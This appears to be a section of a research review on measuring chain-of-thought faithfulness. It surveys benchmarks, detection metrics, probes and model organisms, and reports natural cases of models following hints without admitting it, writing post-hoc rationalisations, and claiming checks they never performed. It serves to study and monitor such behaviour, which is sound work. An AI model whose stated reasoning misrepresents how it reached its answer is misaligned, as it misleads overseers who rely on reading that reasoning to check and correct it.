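BonaFide contains 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks, each labelled for faithfulness using the behaviour of the model that wrote it. The models were not fine-tuned to reason unfaithfully, and none of the explanations were invented. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran existing metrics on these chains, including one based on unlearning reasoning steps. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for individual steps.

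Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Cohen's d, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of about 0.74, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch roughly 18% of the unfaithful chains. At an AUROC of 0.59, it would catch about 9% of the unfaithful steps, not much better than the 5% it would catch by flagging steps at random.

Later tests on part of the benchmark give a mixed picture. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used 1,016 BonaFide chains in which the wrong answer follows a misleading hint. Of these, 87.5% are unfaithful. With Qwen3 they report these AUROCs:

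| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Answers after part of the text | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | How surprising the text is to the model | 0.582 |
| Answer tracing | The model's output probabilities | 0.683 |
| Information gain | The model's output probabilities | 0.847 |
| Probe on the last tokens | Activations, with labelled training examples | 0.867 |
| Probe on the middle tokens | Activations, with labelled training examples | 0.898 |

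The last three are well above 0.70, but on a narrower task. If every answer in this subset follows the hint, the faithful chains are presumably those that admit following it, so a detector only has to find the admissions. Information gain's performance seems to depend heavily on this kind of case, since its AUROC with Qwen3 was between 0.52 and 0.69 on four other sets of chains.

The probe results also need to be interpreted cautiously, because Wang and colleagues replayed every chain through the same two models, whichever model had written it. When Qwen3 processes another model's text, its activations depend only on the prompt and the text, so they can't contain any trace of the other model's computation that the text doesn't carry. A probe can still be useful if it recognises how models write when they follow a hint, but it is then detecting patterns in the text rather than observing the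 process that produced the answer.

### Three classifiers, one set of chains

Even when the answer proves that a hint had an effect, someone has to decide whether the chain of thought admits it. The way they decide can change the results a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases from the *Lie to Me* experiments in which a model had switched to the hinted wrong answer, and compared the two classification methods used there with a keyword search alone:

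| Classifier | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models for the rest | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, such as a professor suggesting an answer. The keyword-and-panel method counted 97.3% of these chains as faithful, while Sonnet counted only 53.9%. The first method alone accepted 883 chains, and Sonnet alone accepted 2. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, but two classifiers labelling at random at the same rates would agree on 54%.

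Young traces the difference to two meanings of acknowledging a hint. For example, a model may write that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. A keyword search finds the mention of the professor and accepts the chain. Sonnet rejects it, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as a coincidence. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to compare them with. Sonnet's reading seems better for judging faithfulness here, because the model had chosen a different answer without the hint, which makes its account of an independent analysis doubtful.

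The method also affects the ranking of models besides the two OLMo models. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the keyword-and-panel method but seventh by Sonnet.

The disagreement between the two sets of labels limits how well a metric can score. A detector that perfectly reproduced the keyword-and-panel labels for the professor hints would flag only 54 of the 937 chains that Sonnet labels unfaithful, and would pass nearly all the chains that Sonnet labels faithful. Its AUROC against Sonnet's labels would be 0.53. A detector that reproduced Sonnet's labels would score 0.76 against the keyword-and-panel labels. A poor AUROC may therefore show that the metric and the labels use different definitions, even if both are applied without error.

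### Passing on an organism and failing on a single chain

BonaFide's best result, an AUROC of 0.70 on natural chains, doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because a metric can clearly separate two models' averages and still be a poor guide to any one response. An AUROC of 0.70 is equivalent to a d of 0.74 between flawed and healthy chains. If a metric separates chains that well and every chain from an organism has the flaw, the organism's average over 100 puzzles will differ from the healthy model's by about five standard errors.

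Ordinary models mix the two kinds of chain. A model may follow a hint silently on one question and work the next one out in writing. If one chain in five is flawed, the average moves by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which is roughly one standard error with 100 puzzles. Seeing this shift as clearly as the organism's would take about 2,500 puzzles. Even then, the average wouldn't identify the flawed chains. Among 1,000 chains, of which 200 are flawed, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 37 correct alarms and 40 false ones.

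The flaw may also be smaller in natural chains. The internalised organism is supposed to write about the wrong puzzle throughout, whereas a natural chain can contain twenty sentences of real working and one changed sign that produces the hinted answer. Deleting the whole chain would then hurt the answer about as much as deleting a faithful one. Finding the one bad sentence is harder, as the step-level AUROC of 0.59 suggests.

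How well a metric works also depends on what its scores can be compared with. Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer, and Liu and colleagues can compare a model with its own earlier checkpoint on the same type of puzzle. A developer looking at a single natural chain has neither comparison, and the scores of healthy chains vary a lot by task. The healthy control's necessity score was close to zero on Calendar Arithmetic, so a threshold that suited another puzzle could have flagged most of its date calculations.

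Finally, some of the apparent failures may be correct measurements of a different property. Zaman and Srivastava's work on hints showed that an answer can depend on a chain of thought that never mentions the hint, and a deletion metric that detects this dependence is correct. Early answering's score of 0.528 on the hinted BonaFide chains is what one would expect if a model's dependence on its chain has little to do with whether the chain mentions the hint.

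## Whether trained unfaithfulness resembles the natural kind

A metric that works on model organisms is useful only if ordinary models share the features it responds to. For example, a test that detects post-hoc reasoning when the answer is in the prompt may miss it when the model computes the answer itself before writing its reasoning. To judge the resemblance, we need to know what unfaithful reasoning looks like in models that weren't trained to produce it.

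### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for natural unfaithfulness in answers to plain factual questions, without adding hints or editing the text. They asked each question in two versions that can't have the same answer, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is not. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

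The study used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten responses to each version. A pair counts as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differs by at least 50 percentage points, the model leans toward yes or no on that type of question, and the version it gets wrong is the one whose right answer goes against the lean. Rates for models from 2024 and 2025 varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
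| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the figures fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. One of them then checked 300 of the remaining pairs and judged about 2% still ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen models have rates below that, so the remaining ambiguity could explain much of those rates, although an ambiguous pair wouldn't necessarily meet all three conditions. Claude's 0.04% is also partly due to caution, because the model declined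 to answer more often with the smaller thinking budget.

It is also uncertain whether the flagged reasoning is post-hoc. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and a model that recalls a wrong release date and reasons from it is mistaken but faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts in both versions and changed only the argument. In another 52%, only the facts changed. They suspect motivated selection there too, since the facts were right in one version and wrong in the other. But a pair is flagged only if the model mostly gets one version wrong, so we would expect that pattern whether the model chose facts to fit its answer or the wording affected its recall.

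The same study found a more local flaw in solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the model had done no such examination. Most of the steps in a solution like this may still be honest.

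### Writing on after the answer is known

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when large reasoning models arrive at their answers. They cut chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe read the model's activations up to the cut, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and another language model, the monitor, read the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though the question were still open, which they call performative reasoning.

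Their performativity score compares how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rises over the course of the reasoning. A score near zero means that the two rise together. MMLU questions mostly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, or 41%, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. One question asked what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was already high when the prompt ended, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, says on its web page for *Reasoning Theater* that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception.

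The 41% is the closest estimate here of how often post-hoc reasoning occurs naturally, but it may be too high, because a probe can predict an answer that later text would still change, as Cox and colleagues found with smaller models. The probe may also be detecting which option the model represents as true, before the model has settled on an answer.

Words such as "wait" are weak evidence that some of the deliberation is real. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU responses and 2.0% of steps in the 215 confident ones. Boppana and colleagues conclude in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's estimate shifts a lot. A ratio of about two to one doesn't support that, and the moments didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence either.

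The contrast between the two sets of questions raises doubt about whether Liu and colleagues' post-hoc organism resembles natural post-hoc reasoning. They needed puzzles that a model can hardly solve without writing out its reasoning, and natural post-hoc reasoning should be rarest on such puzzles.

### Following hints without admitting it

Unfaithfulness also occurs naturally when a model follows a hint without mentioning it, but recent Anthropic system cards suggested that newer models hardly follow hints. Redwood Research tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely mentioned doing so.

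Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because a model that failed a question once might have solved it unaided on a second attempt. When Redwood Research resampled the questions and dropped those that a model ever got right unaided, the gap fell to 19 points.

Benchmarks sometimes use misleading hints, as BonaFide does in some of its cases. If models are more likely to hide their use of a hint when it is correct, a test set with only incorrect hints will underrepresent the cases where the chain of thought reveals least.

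The rates are less certain. Redwood Research couldn't reproduce the 39% disclosure rate that *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave for DeepSeek R1. R1 looked far more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a figure close to the original. For many newer models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning.

### Human labels for ordinary reasoning

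A benchmark labelled by people might offer a more direct test. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, checked each other's labels and discarded cases they couldn't resolve. In the end, they labelled more than 300 chains as unfaithful.

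The experts' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But it was measured after the discussions, so it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same label independently.

Shen and colleagues' experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an explanation that considers only evidence for one option. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc and 58% as spurious, meaning the steps didn't properly connect to the question or the answer. They would have labelled a post-hoc chain as faithful if it read exactly like a genuine solution. The labels therefore cover only unfaithfulness that a careful reader can notice, while a metric is also supposed to find unfaithfulness that a reader can't.

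This probably gives an advantage to detectors that also read the text. Of the eleven that Shen and colleagues tested, language models acting as judges did best overall. Interventions did well in places. On algebra problems answered by Llama, inserting mistakes achieved an F1 score of 66.7, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that get flagged.)

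### A metric that points the wrong way

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi asked how much of this detection is really the detection of wrong answers. The version of the benchmark they used has 1,303 fully labelled chains:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |

Suppose a detector flags every wrong answer and nothing else. It catches 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains, or 69%, and correctly passes 682 of the 963 faithful ones, or 71%. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of these two rates, so the detector scores about 0.70 without looking at the reasoning. It needs the answer key, so it isn't usable in practice, but a faithfulness metric ought to score higher than it does.

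The step-removal metric didn't clear it. This metric deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. For a chain C with T steps and an answer a, the score is

S = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|.

If the answer starts at 0.9 and deleting each of four steps in turn leaves it at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the changes are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and S is 0.10. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues report these AUROCs for detecting unfaithful chains:

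| Signal | All chains | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The judge's figures come from all 1,303 chains. The other figures come from the 633 chains, all from Llama and Qwen, for which the benchmark had stored step-removal scores. Of these, 270 had wrong answers and 363 had right ones.

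The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was the only signal to beat answer correctness. It saw the question and the full response but not the right answer. On questions the model answered wrongly, the judge did noticeably worse. No metric did detectably better than chance on those questions, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

A score of 0.349 is well below 0.5, so unfaithful chains tended to depend more on their individual steps than faithful ones did. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that actually solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a rationalisation may be tied so closely to its answer that the model loses the answer without that step. In their view, the metric measures how tightly the text and the answer are coupled rather than faithfulness.

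The first half of this account is convincing. If we delete "four 1s and three 0s" from a solution to the swapping puzzle, a capable model can redo the count. The second half is odd, because a model that had already settled on an answer should still give it after its justification is removed.

The average scores suggest a simpler explanation for the inversion, which assumes nothing about how rationalisations are built. Faithful chains with right answers averaged 0.230, while the other three groups, including faithful chains with wrong answers, averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. The metric may mainly be detecting questions that are easy for the model and that it answers with confidence, whatever it writes.

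The inversion doesn't necessarily apply to Liu and colleagues' necessity score, which removes the whole text. A model can fill in one missing step from the steps around it, but if it can't solve a puzzle without writing, it has nothing to work from once all the steps are removed.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The annotators plausibly knew which answers were right when they judged the reasoning. If so, they may have looked harder for flaws in the reasoning behind wrong answers, and a detector of wrong answers would partly be predicting how closely the annotators looked. Angdembay and colleagues found the same pattern with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no faithfulness label, but that label comes from the same human annotation, so it could have the same bias.

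The share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers also changed between versions of the benchmark. In Shen and colleagues' paper, it was 204 of 389 (52%), not 69%. On those counts, flagging every wrong answer would have an AUROC of only about 0.64. The older labels are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the other comparisons on them.

Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second test set without annotators, using their strict hint label. The unfaithful cases were multiple-choice algebra questions on which Llama or Qwen switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a hint that the text never mentioned. The genuine cases were responses that had been right without a hint. Step removal again gave inverted scores, 0.389 for Llama (181 responses) and 0.251 for Qwen (186).

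Both groups end in right answers, so correctness can't explain this result. Difficulty still can, because the genuine cases come from questions the model could solve without help. The context is also a problem because the metric, as described, gives the model the question, the options and the reasoning, but apparently not the hint. Without the source of its answer, the model has to rely on what the text preserves.

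The prompt for Liu and colleagues' post-hoc organism, by contrast, still contains the answer. That alone may explain much of why measured dependence on the text is low for the organism and high for the hinted responses.

### Which artificial cases carry over

*Two Regimes* also includes a direct test of whether artificial unfaithfulness resembles the kind that people label. It compares two ways of making post-hoc reasoning:

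- For instructed rationalisations, the researchers gave a model the right answer and asked for convincing steps leading to it.
- For hint-induced changes, they used the method just described on a larger set of maths questions. This gave 185 changed answers and 428 genuine solutions for Llama, and 70 and 464 for Qwen.

They trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the text to separate each kind from genuine solutions, then tested the probes on the human-labelled chains. The AUROCs below are averaged over all layers, to avoid picking out a layer that scored well by chance. The p-value is the probability of an average at least that high if the labels were shuffled.

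| Model | Probe trained on | Human-labelled, wrong answers | Human-labelled, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructed | 0.431 (not significant) | 0.557 (p = 0.116) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hint-induced | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.555 (p = 0.108) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructed | Not reported | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hint-induced | 0.484 (p = 0.741) | 0.425 (p = 0.930) |

Probes trained on instructed rationalisations detected others of the same kind in all seven models tested, with AUROCs of up to 0.81, but did not carry over to the human-labelled cases. Probes trained on hint-induced changes carried over in one of the four cells, and that result remained significant after correction for the two tests planned in advance (p = 0.034). When the hinted questions came from LogiQA instead of maths, the pattern reversed, and the probes carried over for Qwen (0.553, p = 0.046)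 but not for Llama. This last result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

These are small effects from small samples. The Llama test sets had 144 chains with wrong answers and 163 with right answers, and only 26 of the chains with right answers were unfaithful. If the scores for faithful and unfaithful chains follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.616 and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 11% of unfaithful chains.

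The hint labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of its supposedly hint-dependent questions when asked once more without a hint, so some of the switches may have been due to chance. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 questions that Llama failed on both extra attempts, the AUROC was similar (0.596) but no longer significant (p = 0.078).

It is also strange that the successful transfer was from hint-induced chains, which all end in right answers, to chains that end in wrong ones. Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because a probe trained on the questions alone didn't transfer. But the probes can't have detected the hint's direct effect, since the researchers removed the hint before recording the activations. They detected something in how the model represents the question and the finished text.

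Liu and colleagues' post-hoc organism is closest to the instructed kind, because its prompt also supplies the answer and asks for plausible reasoning. The failed transfer is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on that organism to work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' metrics, because they use answer probabilities instead of activations and *Two Regimes* didn't test them.

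### Flaws that nobody wrote into the data

The organisms in the central study learn to produce flawed text by imitation. A flaw may resemble natural unfaithfulness more closely if it develops because it helps the model, as the GRPO organism's use of hints did. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) produced such a flaw in three-layer transformers, which are small enough to study in detail.

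The task is arithmetic modulo 97, written in two steps. For example, a training sequence might read

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The middle expression is the chain of thought. In some sequences, the researchers replaced a number in the question or in the middle expression with a random one but left the final answer unchanged. A model can then predict the answer either by finishing the middle expression or by doing the whole calculation internally from the question.

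Changing the 18 to 30 tests whether the model uses its written step. A model that uses the step should now answer 11 (30 − 19), while one that skips it should still answer 96. Wang and colleagues made random changes like this and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

The models used the written steps when few of them were wrong, but above a certain level of noise they calculated the answer from the question instead. Suppose 10% of the written steps contain a random number but only 1% of the questions do. Finishing the calculation from the written step gives the right answer about 90% of the time, while going back to the question gives it about 99% of the time. Training rewards the better prediction, so the model learns to ignore its own reasoning even though none of the examples included an instruction to do so.

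The models didn't switch as soon as the question became slightly more reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to a preference for simpler rules, since finishing the written step takes one operation and starting from the question takes two. When the researchers made the question harder, the models tolerated more noise before switching. At the noise levels in the example, a model first learned to use the written step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally ignored the step.

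Liu and colleagues' internalised organism is an extreme version of this set-up, because the written reasoning in its training examples is never useful and the final answer is always right. Based on the arithmetic experiment, it should learn to solve the puzzles internally. It failed to do so on Calendar Arithmetic, which fits the finding that models switch to internal reasoning less readily when calculations are harder. It also had far less training, with 5,000 examples per puzzle compared with 2 million for the small transformers.

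With a noise-based model organism, researchers could vary the share of wrong steps and check whether a metric's score changes with it, instead of comparing a single flawed model with a healthy one. The noise is also realistic, because a developer who keeps every worked solution with a right final answer will keep some with wrong intermediate steps. But the experiment used no ordinary language or reinforcement learning, and nobody knows whether a large model would have a sharp threshold, or where it would lie.

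### Traces of the training data

Model organisms may also be too easy to detect, for reasons unrelated to their flaw. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave risky advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

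The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the difference across samples. They then used the logit lens and a related method to translate the average difference into tokens. For an organism trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". Adding the average difference to an organism's activations as it wrote made it produce text like its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

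A GPT-5 agent used these clues to try to work out what each organism had been trained to do. It did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. The traces probably come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, but some organisms then learned their intended behaviour less well.

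None of the 33 models had a flawed chain of thought, but the organisms in the central study meet the condition that seems to cause the traces, because each was trained on thousands of examples of one type of puzzle. The training data for the encoded Largest Island organism also used "reef", "plankton" and "kraken" in place of ordinary words. A detector that reads activations might therefore detect this sea vocabulary rather than encoded reasoning in general.

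This problem affects Liu and colleagues' metrics less, since they don't use activations. The healthy control helps only partly, because it was never exposed to the codebook or the off-topic solutions. Detectors based on probes or transcoders need more protection, such as diluted training data and a control exposed to the same unusual words without having to reason in them.

### What natural cases can't provide

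One advantage of model organisms is the record of what the researchers did. Anyone can check whether the answer was in the prompt or which codebook the model used, even if the model's internal computation remains uncertain. Without such a record, even the labels can be hard to interpret. The documentation for FaithCoT-Bench at one point reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, and Angdembay and colleagues had to reconstruct their meaning from the stored answers. In the current data, 107 chains count as unfaithful with a right answer, compared with 185 in the original paper.

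Researchers can also train another copy of a model organism with a different random seed, stop at an earlier checkpoint or use half as much flawed data. A natural model has one training history, which outsiders usually can't rerun.

Model organisms are most useful for showing that a metric fails. A metric's success on an organism is weak evidence that it works on natural cases, because the success may depend on a shared theme, an unusual prompt or an answer left in view. Failure is more informative, provided the organism really has the flaw it was trained to have.
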